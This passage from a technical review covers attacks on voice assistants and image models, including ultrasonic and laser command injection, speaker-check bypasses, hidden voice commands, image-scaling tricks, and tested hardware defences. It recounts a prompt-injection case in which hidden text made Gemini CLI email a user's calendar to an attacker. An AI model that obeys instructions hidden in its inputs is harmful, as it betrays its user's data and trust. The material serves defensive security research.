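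The distances they report are less useful, because it is unclear whether they measured them on the new devices or took them from the original papers. Their own measurements mainly concern devices fitted with a protective cover. They give success rates of 100% at 19.8 metres for a later version of the attack by Zhang's group, 50% at 7.62 metres for the Illinois attack and over 80% at 3.8 metres for NUIT. The 7.62 metres is exactly the 25 feet that Roy and colleagues claimed in 2018.

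Work on the transmitters has also continued. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) uses structures shaped to control sound, and still relies on the square law to recover the command.

Neither Ning's group nor Liu's identifies any of its targets as an assistant built on a large audio-language model, which takes sound as a direct input alongside text. Such a model would still receive sound through the same kinds of microphone, so a false command could reach it in the same way. But the success rates from older assistants do not carry over, because a model that uses context might guess a word that an older recogniser would miss, or might treat a sudden, faint command as background speech. Testing the model with digital files would show how it responds to a given recording, but a trial with a physical device is needed to show whether a microphone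 would produce that recording from ultrasound, light or a vibrating table.

### Recognising the owner's voice

Some assistants check whether the speaker sounds like the owner. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2017 by training Siri on an iPhone 4S with one synthetic voice and then playing "Hey Siri" in 89 others. Siri rejected 54 and accepted 35, so an attacker could try one voice after another until one worked. The researchers also woke the phone with a "Hey Siri" spliced together from other words in the trained voice. Once awake, Siri accepted a command in every synthetic voice they tried.

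Sugawara and colleagues found the same gap on newer phones from Apple and Google, which checked the voice only during the wake word. A phone trained on a woman's voice obeyed a command in a man's voice, as long as the woman's voice had said the wake word. They then trained three phones and an iPad on a real woman's voice, searched 18 English voices from a public text-to-speech website for a match, and found one for each device. Using these synthetic wake words did not increase the power the laser attack needed or reduce its range.

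With voice cloning, attackers no longer need to search for a matching voice. Liu and colleagues needed only about five seconds of the owner's speech to produce the commands in their table trials, and the success rates include the voice check. Roy and colleagues did not test this step but assumed that the attacker already had a synthetic copy of the owner's wake word, so their ranges for phones apply only to such an attacker.

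On the smart speakers that Sugawara and colleagues tested, voice recognition was off by default and served mainly to personalise the service. When it was switched on, Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases requested by an unfamiliar voice but still unlocked doors for it. Some locks also required a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before the user had to open the phone app, but Google left the PIN check to the lock's manufacturer. One popular lock had no limit on attempts, and a program that spoke every four-digit code through a Google Home could open the door within 36 hours. Garage door openers often required no PIN at all.

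## Experiments on the digital steps between the converter and the model

In these trials, several programs in the assistants changed the converter's samples before a recogniser received them. This can bring back the ordering problem found in the hardware, with a person or a checking program examining one version of a signal and the model receiving another. Between 2016 and 2025, researchers used this difference to give speech recognisers commands that people took for noise, and to hide written instructions in ordinary-looking pictures.

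### How preprocessing changes speech

Many devices record 48,000 samples a second, while speech recognisers typically work with 16,000. The simplest way to resample is to keep every third sample. A 15 kHz tone in the recording would then alias to 1 kHz, so a program that checks the original recording would examine a different sound from the one the model receives. A correct resampler first removes everything above 8 kHz, the highest frequency that the new rate can represent.

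That filter prevents the false tone, but an attacker can exploit it. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, added strong tones above 8 kHz to spoken commands. Loud enough tones can drown out the words for a listener, but the filter removes the tones before the command reaches the recogniser.

Automatic gain control amplifies quiet recordings to a standard level. A gain of 100 raises a faint command from an amplitude of 0.005 to 0.5 before it reaches the recogniser, so a check that skips quiet recordings has to run after this step. Some recognisers cancel differences in volume altogether. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) explains that CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, subtracts a running average from its features. These features come from the logarithm of the sound's intensity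 $E$. Since $\log(gE) = \log g + \log E$, a volume change that multiplies $E$ by $g$ only adds a constant, which the subtraction removes.

Silence removal drops the weak parts of a signal. Carlini and colleagues call this filtering rudimentary because it passes any sound that is strong enough and in the frequency range of a voice. If the software joins the remaining parts, words that a listener heard far apart reach the recogniser next to each other. Silence removal might protect a system by accident if it discarded a disguised command as noise. Abdullah and colleagues tested this by running a standard speech detector from telephony on 36 of their disguised commands, and it located the speech correctly in all of them.

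Noise suppression estimates the steady background at each frequency, often during pauses, and subtracts it. Suppose the background at some frequency has an intensity of 90, and the background plus a command has an intensity of 100. After an ideal subtraction, the recogniser receives 10, all of it from the command, while a person in the room hears mostly background. Real noise suppressors make errors, so one would have to measure how much of the command remains after suppression in a given product.

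Compression reduces the data needed for a call or a stream by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. An attacker's signal is therefore more likely to survive compression if it depends on coarse features rather than fine detail.

### Why many sounds share nearly the same features

The last step discards much of the signal by reducing each short frame of sound to a few numbers. In Sphinx, a frame contains 410 samples, of which 250 overlap with the previous frame and 160 are new, and the software reduces it to 13 numbers. An attacker who wants a frame with particular features therefore has to satisfy 13 equations with 160 unknowns. If the equations were linear and independent, 147 of the unknowns would remain free. The real equations are not linear, but the attacker has a similar surplus of choices. Sphinx also calculates 26 numbers that describe how the first 13 change from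 frame to frame. These limit the choice of successive frames but contain no new information about the waveform.

Part of the loss occurs when the software takes the intensity of each frequency. A Fourier transform describes each frequency by a complex number $a + bi$, and the software keeps only its magnitude, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The numbers $3+4i$ and $5$ both have magnitude 5, although they describe waves with different timing. Playing a frame backwards has the same kind of effect. If $X_k$ is a component of a frame of $N$ samples and $X'_k$ is the same component of the reversed frame, then

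$$|X'_k| = \left|e^{2\pi i k/N}\,\overline{X_k}\right| = |X_k|,$$

where the bar means that the sign of the imaginary part has changed. The reversed frame sounds different but has exactly the same intensities. The mel step then adds up the intensities within each band, so a band containing 4 and 6 gives the same total as one containing 5 and 5.

Designers discard these details because they vary between speakers and rooms without changing the words. But listeners notice some of them. A recording with thousands of small breaks in its waveform sounds like noise, even if its features are close to those of speech.

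### Commands that sound like noise

Carlini and colleagues began with a method that Vaidya and others had published. A program extracts the features from a spoken command, rebuilds a sound from those features alone, and adds noise. The attacker keeps the result if a recogniser still identifies the command and people do not understand it.

They tested three commands on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's recogniser, in a conference room with loudspeakers about 3 metres away. To test whether people could understand the commands, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe them. No worker heard both versions of the same command.

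| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, disguised | Listeners, normal | Listeners, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

On average, the phones understood 60% of the disguised commands and the listeners 41%. The disguise failed for "Call 911", which listeners understood more often than the normal version, although Carlini and colleagues had judged it unintelligible. Listeners understood 24% of the other two commands combined. They could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for each correct answer, so a device owner who heard a command once would probably do worse. The phones stopped detecting speech beyond 3.5 metres, so the attack had a short range.

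A second attack used full knowledge of how Sphinx works. A program built a waveform from the sequence of speech sounds in the target phrase, rather than altering a recording. It used about four frames for each sound, whereas a person's speech might fill a dozen. The first results failed when played aloud because a loudspeaker cannot reproduce very sharp spikes. The researchers therefore included the loudspeaker in the optimisation. The computer played each attempt, recorded it and corrected the error, and took 32 hours to make one command.

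Sphinx recognised this command in 82 of 100 attempts from half a metre away, in a room with almost no background noise. Only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for a phrase spoken by a person. In another test, the disguised command came between two spoken ones. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, and the others apparently took it for noise.

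Abdullah and colleagues wanted an attack that did not depend on one recogniser or loudspeaker. They distorted commands in four ways: reversing short pieces of the waveform, changing its phase at random, speeding it up, and adding high tones. They tested the results on ten systems that transcribe speech and two that identify speakers, including services from Google, IBM and Microsoft. They report a success rate of 100%, meaning that they found at least one working version of each phrase for each system they tested it on. For the commercial services, finding a working version took fewer than ten queries.

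The most effective distortion reversed pieces as short as 1 millisecond, but a typical recogniser uses 20-millisecond frames, so the equation for a reversed frame does not apply exactly. The attack probably also relied on the width of the mel bands and on the recognisers' tolerance of imperfect speech. No recogniser identified a command with pieces shorter than 1 millisecond.

Abdullah and colleagues then played commands through a loudspeaker to a microphone one foot (30 cm) away and passed the recordings to seven recognisers. Google and Bing transcribed all four phrases, IBM and Houndify three, and Wit.ai, a service from Facebook, two. Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 recordings the researchers tried on it. A version of Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, failed on the first set of commands but transcribed all four when the researchers used less distorted ones. Because the researchers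 sent the recordings to the recognisers as files, they did not test the wake word or the other steps of a complete voice assistant.

Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listener study. They argued that an online test has too many uncontrolled variables, such as listeners' hearing and equipment, and relied instead on published research about human hearing. That research supports the idea that broken waveforms and loud high tones make speech harder to follow, but it does not establish how many people would understand a particular recording. The "Call 911" result shows how badly researchers can misjudge this. The study is therefore good evidence that recognisers accept heavily distorted speech, but weaker evidence that people cannot understand it.

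### Clear speech that machines misread

The same laboratory at the University of Florida also pursued the opposite goal. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) altered speech so that people could still understand it but machines could not. They had in mind a dissident trying to evade automated surveillance of phone calls. Their program splits a recording into components, deletes the weakest and recombines the rest. It adjusts the amount deleted to find the smallest change that causes an error, which takes at most 15 queries. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

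The researchers tested five speech recognisers, including two from Google, on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. The attack eventually caused errors in at least 85% of the words on every recogniser, while the average distortion stayed below that of a common phone codec. Deleting half the components of a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long, could also cause errors in the words after it, and Wit.ai transcribed one altered 11-word sentence as "nope".

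The claim that the attack transfers between systems is based on an estimate. Abdullah and colleagues calculated the average distortion needed to mislead each recogniser, then counted the share of recordings made for another recogniser that reached that level. By this measure, recordings made for Google's phone-call model had a 42 to 87% chance of misleading the other four, while those made for DeepSpeech had only a 3% chance of misleading Google's phone-call model. Playing the recordings to each recogniser would have been a stronger test. In a separate experiment, they sent successful recordings over a mobile network to an iPhone 6, and many caused errors despite compression and lost data.

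In the listener study, 61 people each transcribed a phone call of about a minute in which some parts had been altered. Their average accuracy was 0.98 for normal speech and 0.90 for altered speech. Abdullah and colleagues report no significant difference, because the test gave $p = 0.024$ and they had set a strict threshold of 0.01 in advance. The loss of accuracy would be significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05, and missing a stricter threshold does not show that the alterations had no effect. The study does support the claim that most people could still understand the speech.

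### What carries over to speech models of 2025 and 2026

These success rates are for recognisers from 2016 to 2019 and do not apply to current models. Software that performs the same reduction still loses the same information, however large the model is.

A model that learns its own features could in principle keep more of the original sound, but the older experiments are poor evidence on this. The hidden-command study lists Mozilla's DeepSpeech, on which the attack worked, as a system with learned features, but the Kenansville study describes Mozilla's version as using conventional mel features.

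Training a speech recognition model on a wide range of poor recordings may make it harder to mislead with damaged speech, but more likely to find a command in what people take for noise. Google's phone-call model, trained on compressed calls, resisted the Kenansville attack better than Google's ordinary model. Kaldi rejected the most distorted hidden commands, which the researchers attributed to a lack of noisy recordings in its training data. The trade-off is an inference from these two older models, and testing it would require playing both kinds of sound to current ones.

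If the model can also use tools, a hidden command could work as a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material such as a document or picture that a language model follows as if it came from the user. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a study of this attack in pictures by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends research on voice AI as a next step. The abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists audio transformations among the steps attackers could exploit but gives no success rates for them.

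### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

Many image models accept pictures of only one size, so a program has to resize each picture first. If the program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by nearest-neighbour sampling, it keeps one pixel from each 4 by 4 block and ignores the other 15, so the kept pixels alone determine what the model receives.

Suppose the picture is dark grey, with a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker sets only the pixels that the program will keep to 255. The model receives a completely white picture. In the original, the average brightness is

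$$\frac{15 \times 40 + 255}{16} \approx 53,$$

so from a normal distance a person still sees dark grey, though close inspection might reveal a grid of dots. The attacker can choose each of these pixels separately and so make the small picture show anything. If the program shrinks a picture by a factor of $k$ in each direction, only one pixel in $k^2$ matters, so the attack becomes easier to hide as the picture gets larger.

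Qixue Xiao and colleagues published this kind of attack in 2019, in *Seeing is Not Believing*. Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021), an article on a security research blog, describes their example, a picture of sheep that turns into a wolf when a program shrinks it. In general, the attacker has an innocent picture $S$ and a target $T$, and looks for a picture $A$ that solves

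$$\min_A \lVert A - S\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{scale}(A) \approx T.$$

The model does not appear in the equation, so one attack can affect any model that uses the same resizing step. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) stresses this point.

Smoother resizing methods are not necessarily safe. Bicubic interpolation calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives them very unequal weights. When a common version shrinks an image by a factor of four without extra smoothing, each of the four middle pixels has a weight of about 0.32, while the other 12 have weights close to zero or slightly negative. Brightening the middle four by 60 raises the new pixel by about 76 but the average brightness of the block by only 15.

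Properly filtered resizing removes this advantage. If the program averages all 16 pixels with equal weight, the white picture in the first example comes out at 53, close to what a person sees. To make the result white, the attacker would have to make all 16 pixels white, which anyone would notice. A program can also repair the picture before shrinking it by replacing each pixel that the resizing step would use with the median of the pixels around it. In the example, the surrounding pixels are all 40, so 40 replaces the false 255.

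In *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, Quiring's co-author Konrad Rieck says that the group found a few resizing methods that withstand the attack and developed a way to reconstruct altered pictures. Quiring and colleagues claim that their defence prevents all variants of the attack, and they tested it against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and try to get around it. The claim covers only attacks on the resizing step, so an adversarial example that survives resizing could still mislead the model. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) examines the weaknesses of the resizing step and the model together. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reported that a program could also reliably detect attacks that change the whole picture, even against adaptive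 attackers.

### Hidden instructions in production systems

Many newer models accept pictures of different sizes, but the products that use them often still shrink large ones. In August 2025, Trail of Bits showed that this shrinking could expose a language model to hidden instructions. The researchers altered the dark areas of a large picture so that they turned red when a program shrank it, leaving black text readable against the red. The text was not visible at full size.

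The attack worked on Google's Gemini through its web page and programming interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, on Google's Vertex AI Studio, and on another company's product, Genspark. The products used different resizing methods, and software libraries implement the same method differently, so the researchers first had to identify each product's method and implementation from the effect on test patterns. The study demonstrates the attack but reports no success rates.

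In the most serious demonstration, a user gave a picture to Gemini CLI, a tool that runs Gemini from a command line. The model followed instructions in the hidden text and emailed the user's calendar entries to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The user saw no preview of the smaller picture. Vertex AI Studio did show a preview, but of the original picture rather than the one the model received.

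Google's reply is available only second-hand, in AllMind AI's market-news summary *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*. According to the summary, Google acknowledged the findings but said they were not a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration, because a user has to override safety settings for the attack to succeed. Trail of Bits says it also used a default configuration, but it is referring to the one for Zapier, which let the model use Zapier's tools without asking the user, so both statements can be true. Google's argument concerns whether the model could act on the hidden text, and does not explain why the user and the model should receive different pictures.

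Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, and to show the user the result if a product has to change a picture. It also considers it unreliable to look for the least vulnerable resizing method, which seems to contradict the finding that a few methods withstand the attack. The disagreement depends partly on who controls the software. A developer who runs the whole system can choose a method that averages properly and check that nothing resizes the picture again, but one who sends pictures to another company's model may not know what happens to them there.

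### Checking exactly what the model receives

A system can avoid the mismatch by doing all its preprocessing first, saving the result, checking it, and giving the model that same saved copy. The check would then find the wolf or the red area with text in the shrunken picture, and the command in the resampled sound, without the high tones that hid it. It would still have to recognise these as harmful, which is difficult for written instructions because many ordinary pictures contain text.

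Filtered resizing adds protection when a person checks only the original picture. It keeps the original and the smaller copy similar, so the person's judgement of the original is a fair guide to the copy. It does not remove an instruction that is present at both sizes but too faint or small for the person to notice. Trail of Bits therefore considers explicit user approval of sensitive actions a stronger defence, because it applies even if the hidden instruction reaches the model.

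Checking only the final version can also make detection harder. The features of a hidden voice command are almost the same as those of an ordinary one, so a program that examined only the features would accept it. The broken waveform that could reveal the attack exists only in the earlier recording. A system has to examine the final version to learn what the model will act on, and an earlier version to look for signs of tampering. Even having a person listen to exactly what the model receives may not help against the Kenansville attack, because the person hears clear speech that the model gets wrong.

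These checks cannot undo changes made by the analogue circuit. If a microphone has turned an ultrasonic command into audible speech, a correct resampler keeps that speech because it lies below 8 kHz. The resampler may also remove evidence by deleting any trace of the ultrasound left between 8 and 24 kHz.

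## Tests of defences in hardware

Engineers can try to weaken an injected signal before the conversion hides its origin. The best-documented defences of this kind are a resin cover for microphones and a protective sound that a phone plays through its own loudspeaker. In their inventors' tests, the cover stopped more than 93% of ultrasonic attacks and the sound stopped more than 98%, but the tests did not include attackers who had adapted to these defences. Many other hardware defences are still proposals.

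### Shields and coverings

A shield weakens an unwanted signal before it reaches the transducer or its wires. Metal blocks radio waves, an opaque layer blocks light, and soft material absorbs sound. A microphone is hard to shield because it needs an opening for speech, and ultrasound can enter the same way. An accelerometer needs no opening, so Trippel and colleagues suggest surrounding it with sound-absorbing material.

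The wiring needs more protection from radio waves than the chip does. Xiao and colleagues report that ordinary radio interference rarely affects the inside of a MEMS sensor, and suppose that its conductors are too small to pick up such long waves. A metal lid over the chip would leave the cable exposed, and in the camera experiment the interference entered mainly through the cable.

### MetaGuardian

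Ning and colleagues designed MetaGuardian to block ultrasound, laser light and adversarial examples with a piece of 3D-printed resin that clips over a microphone. It has no electronics and needs no power. The ultrasound filter consists of small cavities with narrow necks, which absorb sound near their resonant frequency. For a cavity of depth $h$ with a neck of radius $r$, this frequency is

$$f_0 = \frac{v}{4(h+r)},$$

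where $v$ is the speed of sound, 343 metres a second. A cavity tuned to 25 kHz therefore needs $h + r$ to be about 3.4 mm.

A single cavity works over only 1 to 2 kHz, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 cavities. Ning and colleagues reduced this to three by placing the cavities in a row, 0.1 mm apart. Cavities this close influence each other, which widened the frequency range of each almost fourfold in a computer simulation. The three take up 0.8 cubic centimetres and let through less than 15% of the ultrasound in the simulation. Because of the square law, the recovered command would keep at most about 2% of its amplitude if this figure refers to the ultrasound's amplitude, and at most 15% if it refers to its energy.

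A coiled channel, 28.5 mm long, is designed to counter adversarial examples by amplifying sound between 2 and 4 kHz. It does so by a factor of up to 38 in the simulation and 79 inside the phone version of the cover. Attackers often hide their changes in this range, which carries only about a tenth of the information in speech. The amplification is meant to make those changes so strong that they no longer mislead the recogniser. Ning and colleagues chose not to filter the range out because speech recognisers need some of what it contains.

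The phone cover measures 40 by 25 by 15 mm, with 5 mm walls and narrow side channels for speech. A smart speaker needs a smaller block over each microphone. The researchers tested the covers on nine recent phones and speakers in a laboratory with 43 dB of background noise, but used only five of these devices for the adversarial examples.

| Attack | Distance | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of adversarial example | 0.3 to 2 m | 100% |
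| The same, at 65 dB | 0.1 m | over 97% |
| Three ultrasonic attacks | 3.8 to 19.8 m | 100% |
| The same | 0.5 m | over 93% |

The researchers made 30 attempts with each attack, so a score of 93% means that two attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the attacker's true success rate could be from about 1% to 22%. If one attempt in 15 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying has an even chance of getting through within ten.

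The cover protected less well at short range because more ultrasound reached it, and a stronger transmitter farther away should have the same effect. Ning and colleagues used a 3-watt ultrasonic loudspeaker, half the power of the array that Roy's group had used in 2018. They argue that powerful equipment is hard to hide close to a victim, which is reasonable for a loudspeaker array but less so for a transmitter under a table.

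With background noise of about 75 dB, the cover still spoiled 98% of the words in adversarial commands and over 95% of those in ultrasonic commands. When volunteers carried protected devices at 2 metres a second, both figures were above 97%.

To test the cover against lasers, the researchers shone a 60-milliwatt pointer at it from five angles and found that no light reached a sensor behind it. They did not try to inject a command into a microphone with it. The opaque resin should stop a beam that hits a wall of the cover, but tests from five angles cannot rule out a reflection through the channels that let speech in.

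In a test of normal use, ten men, ten women and a speech synthesiser gave commands such as "Play music" and "Open the door", and the devices recognised every one. Recognisers can identify short, familiar phrases even when the sound is poor, so this result is weak evidence about dictation or the sound quality of phone calls. A large boost between 2 and 4 kHz might matter more in those uses.

Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the cover's fixed frequency bands leave it open to adaptive attackers. An attacker could, for instance, choose a carrier above 40 kHz, and Zhang's group had already controlled an iPhone 4s at 42 kHz. The coiled channel has a similar weakness. If it multiplies a frequency by $H(f)$, an attacker who wants the microphone to receive the perturbation $\Delta(f)$ can transmit

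$$\frac{\Delta(f)}{H(f)}.$$

At the frequency where the gain is 38, the attacker would play that component at 1/38 of its original amplitude, which would also make it harder to hear. An attacker could find $H$ by measuring a cover, which anyone can print from public files. Nobody has tested this calculation, which assumes that the channel is a fixed filter and that the cover fits every device the same way.

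The cover also blocks the ultrasound that some assistants use to detect gestures or nearby people, and radio signals can still reach the wiring behind it. Ning and colleagues rate their design as portable in a comparison with other defences, but also list bulk, weight and appearance among its limitations.

### Changes to the sensor's own parts

In their review, Xiao and colleagues rate how much each type of defence requires of a manufacturer. The ratings are their own judgements and are not based on measurements.

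| Change | Skill needed | Cost | Effect on normal use | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer with a narrower response | moderate | low | low | medium |
| Stronger filter | expert | medium | medium | high |
| More linear amplifier | expert | medium | low | medium |
| Anti-aliasing at the converter | moderate | low | low | low |
| Shielding | moderate | medium | medium | medium |
| Randomised output | moderate | low | medium | low |
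| Redundant sensors | moderate | high | high | high |

Zhang and colleagues consider the microphone the root of the problem, because most MEMS microphones in mobile devices pick up sound above 20 kHz. They recommend microphones that suppress these frequencies but did not build one.

Because of the square law, making the transducer less sensitive to ultrasound helps more than making the amplifier more linear. If a manufacturer reduces the transducer's response to ultrasound by 20 dB and the distortion arises later in the circuit, the recovered command becomes 40 dB weaker, and an attacker needs 100 times the power to restore it. If the manufacturer instead reduces the amplifier's coefficient $A_2$ by 20 dB, the command becomes only 20 dB weaker, and the attacker needs ten times the power. A filter between the transducer and the amplifier has the same advantage as a less sensitive transducer,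 but only against distortion that arises after the filter.

An accelerometer that takes 1,500 samples a second needs a filter in front of its converter with a cutoff of 750 Hz or less to prevent aliasing. A first-order filter with a 750 Hz cutoff passes 15% of a 5 kHz vibration, so it would reduce a false signal of 1.9 g to 0.28 g. A standard fourth-order filter would pass 0.05% and leave about 0.001 g. The steeper filter needs more parts or chip area but removes little of the wanted signal below the cutoff.

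This filter does not help if the vibration has already saturated the amplifier and created an offset. Trippel and colleagues recommend an amplifier that can handle larger signals, or a filter before it that removes the resonant frequency. But an amplifier that handles twice the acceleration at the same supply voltage produces half the voltage per unit of acceleration, so small movements are harder to distinguish from noise.

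### Changing when an accelerometer takes its samples

Trippel and colleagues also proposed two low-cost defences that change only the timing of the samples. Both rely on the attacker's sound being periodic and predictable.

Out-of-phase sampling takes two measurements half a cycle of the resonant frequency apart and averages them. The sound pushes the mass one way at the first measurement and the other way at the second, so the two errors cancel. Real movement is much slower and hardly changes between the two. For a vibration of frequency $f$ and a delay $\tau$ between the measurements, the average is

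$$\tfrac12\left[\cos 2\pi f t + \cos 2\pi f(t+\tau)\right] = \cos(\pi f\tau)\,\cos(2\pi f t + \pi f\tau).$$

The factor $\cos(\pi f\tau)$ is the share of the vibration that remains. With $\tau$ set for a resonance of 5.1 kHz, the factor is zero at 5.1 kHz and above 0.999 for a real movement at 50 Hz, but its magnitude is 0.14 at 5.55 kHz. The accelerometer that resonated at 5.1 kHz on its own resonated at up to 5.55 kHz inside a phone, so a manufacturer would have to set the delay for the finished product. An attacker who knows the delay could move slightly away from the cancelled frequency, but would lose some of the resonance that makes the attack possible.

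Randomised sampling instead makes each measurement at an unpredictable moment, so the samples no longer all fall at the same point in the cycle. If the delays vary evenly over a full cycle, the false readings average zero. Single readings can still be wrong by the full amplitude $a$, and the average of $N$ readings has a typical error of

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{2N}}.$$

Averaging 100 readings of a 1 g vibration leaves noise of 0.07 g, but it also slows the sensor's response to real movement. Because the method removes the attacker's control but leaves noise, it would help a car that responds to tilt, but perhaps not a step counter, which had already counted steps from uncontrolled fluctuations.

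Neither method removes the offset that a saturated amplifier creates before sampling. Both also require control over the converter's timing, which software may not have when the converter is inside the accelerometer chip.

### Adding a second sensor

Roy's group suggested adding a microphone to detect ultrasonic carriers but did not test one. A converter must take more than 80,000 samples a second to record a 40 kHz carrier, almost twice the usual rate for audio. An alarm would need only a simple circuit that measures the strength of the ultrasound. The designer also has to decide how the assistant should respond to an alarm. If it stops listening, anyone with an ultrasonic transmitter can disable it, and harmless sources such as gesture sensors may do so too.

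Some designs check that a person is speaking instead of looking for a particular attack. VocalPrint uses millimetre-wave radar to detect vibrations in the user's throat, and another group compared the system's recording with one from a microphone worn on the throat. According to Ning and colleagues, both stopped over 90% of attacks. Both defences could also reject a recording played through an ordinary loudspeaker, which an ultrasound detector would miss, but the first needs a radar unit and the second a headset.

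A dummy sensor has a circuit that matches the real one but does not respond to the quantity being measured. Xiao and colleagues cite a design of this kind that detects radio interference. If the real sensor reports the true signal $s$ plus an error $e$, and the dummy picks up a share $k$ of the same error, subtracting one from the other gives

$$(s + e) - ke = s + (1-k)e.$$

With $k = 0.9$, a false rise of 10 °C shrinks to 1 °C. The value of $k$ depends on how closely the wires match, and may change with frequency. Because the parts at either end of a wire also shift its resonance, the wires could be difficult to match over a wide range of frequencies. An adaptive attacker would look for a frequency that affects the real sensor much more than the dummy.

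This method also needs the interference and the true signal to enter by different routes. A thermometer circuit picks up radio waves through its wires, so a dummy without a working temperature element can still receive them. A microphone, however, picks up both speech and ultrasound through its membrane. Sealing the opening of a dummy microphone to keep out speech would also keep out much of the ultrasound it is meant to detect.

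Adding sensors of the same or another type lets a system compare their readings, but Xiao and colleagues write that interference through a shared power supply can reach all the sensors at once, and that the software combining the readings may rely mainly on one of them. In one study they review, attackers targeted a single sensor and falsified an inclination estimate based on a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. As a cheaper form of redundancy, Xiao and colleagues suggest putting several moving elements with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that no single tone affects them all.

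### Cancelling the injected voice

Zhang and colleagues proposed removing only the false command from the signal. A module placed before the low-pass filter would detect any modulated ultrasonic carrier, recover the voice from it, adjust the volume and subtract the result from the signal. They argue that this would not harm normal speech, because it is unrelated to the noise at ultrasonic frequencies.

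Zhang and colleagues did not build the module, which would have to copy the command accurately to subtract it. If the copy's amplitude is wrong by 10%, 10% of the command remains. If the copy arrives 20 microseconds late, a quarter of a 2 kHz component remains even at the right amplitude. Automatic gain control could then amplify the faint remainder. The module would also have to reproduce the extra $v^2$ term and the uneven response of the particular microphone.

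He, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems*, used an array of extra loudspeakers to interfere with the attack. Ning and colleagues give the array's success rate as over 90% and confirm that the assistant stays usable while the array is running. They consider it impractical for mobile devices because of its size and power needs, and note that it works against only one type of attack.

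### Protective ultrasound from the phone

*SUAD* needs no array because it uses the phone's existing loudspeaker. The phone continuously plays the perturbation described earlier, modulated onto an 18 kHz carrier. Liu and colleagues describe this signal as faint high-frequency noise until an attack begins. The attacker's carrier then mixes with the signal in the microphone and shifts a copy of the perturbation into the frequency range of speech, where it disrupts the command.

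The team tested the defence against its own table attack, SurfingAttack and the airborne ultrasonic attack from Zhang's group. At 50 cm, in normal background noise, it blocked more than 98% of each attack's attempts to wake the assistant. The rate stayed above 98% at every carrier frequency tested, with 100 attempts at each, and different start times made little difference. The team then played 100 spoken wake words to a phone while both the attack and the defence were running, and the defence did not interfere with normal activation.

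These physical trials on phones are important because the digital evaluation was not independent. The team kept adjusting the perturbation until it worked on every sample in the test set, so success on that set would not show that it works on new commands.

The square law raises a question about the explanation. If the attack has carrier frequency $f_c$ and amplitude $a$, and the perturbation $\delta$ is on a carrier at $f_x$, the microphone's output includes, apart from a common factor,

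$$a^2 v + a\,\delta\,(1+v)\cos\left(2\pi(f_c-f_x)t\right).$$

The first term is the command and the second is the disturbance. With an attack at 21 kHz and the defence at 18 kHz, the disturbance is centred on 3 kHz, within the range of speech. With an attack at 40 kHz, it would be centred on 22 kHz, where it would hardly affect a recogniser. By this calculation, the defence should weaken as the attacker's carrier moves away from 18 kHz. But Liu and colleagues found a slight improvement at higher carrier frequencies, which they attribute to dispersion in the table. The square law alone therefore does not explain their results.

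According to the formula, doubling the attack's amplitude makes the command four times as strong but the disturbance only twice as strong, so an attacker with a powerful enough transmitter should be able to overcome the defence. An attacker could also record the protective sound, which repeats in a loop, and design a command that still works while it plays. Liu and colleagues varied the frequency and timing of their attacks but did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

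Constant playback also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues expect it to use little power because the loudspeaker is close to the microphone. But the perturbation spreads out on both sides of its carrier frequency, so a 3 kHz component would put some of the sound at 15 kHz, where many people could hear it. The phone's owner may be less willing than an attacker to tolerate a constant faint whistle.

### Devices already in use

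A better microphone or an earlier filter does not help someone who already owns a phone. Ning and colleagues point out that the membrane and amplifier usually sit inside a closed chip, with nowhere to insert a new part between them. This is also a problem for the cancellation module that Zhang and colleagues proposed for existing microphones, which needs the signal from before the filter. An external filter would need its own microphone and power supply.

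Part of this objection does not apply to add-on designs. A resin cover works on a smart speaker even if the manufacturer gives outsiders no access to the audio. *SUAD* needs only software and a suitable loudspeaker, and an update could change an accelerometer's sampling times if the software controls its converter. But getting these defences into use is difficult. Owners would have to know about a threat they cannot hear, then obtain a cover that fits and leave it on. A manufacturer could reach many more people by sending an update or building the resonators into the case of its next model.

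The recent models in the MetaGuardian tests were still vulnerable, which the age of existing devices does not explain. Xiao and colleagues give some reasons a company might hesitate to redesign a sensor. Shields and filters add size and cost and can weaken the wanted signal, and a more sensitive sensor is also easier to disturb. Where a redesign is impractical, they ask the company to at least disclose the weakness in the data sheet, so that engineers who build the sensor into a product can plan for it.

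### Testing hardware before relying on it

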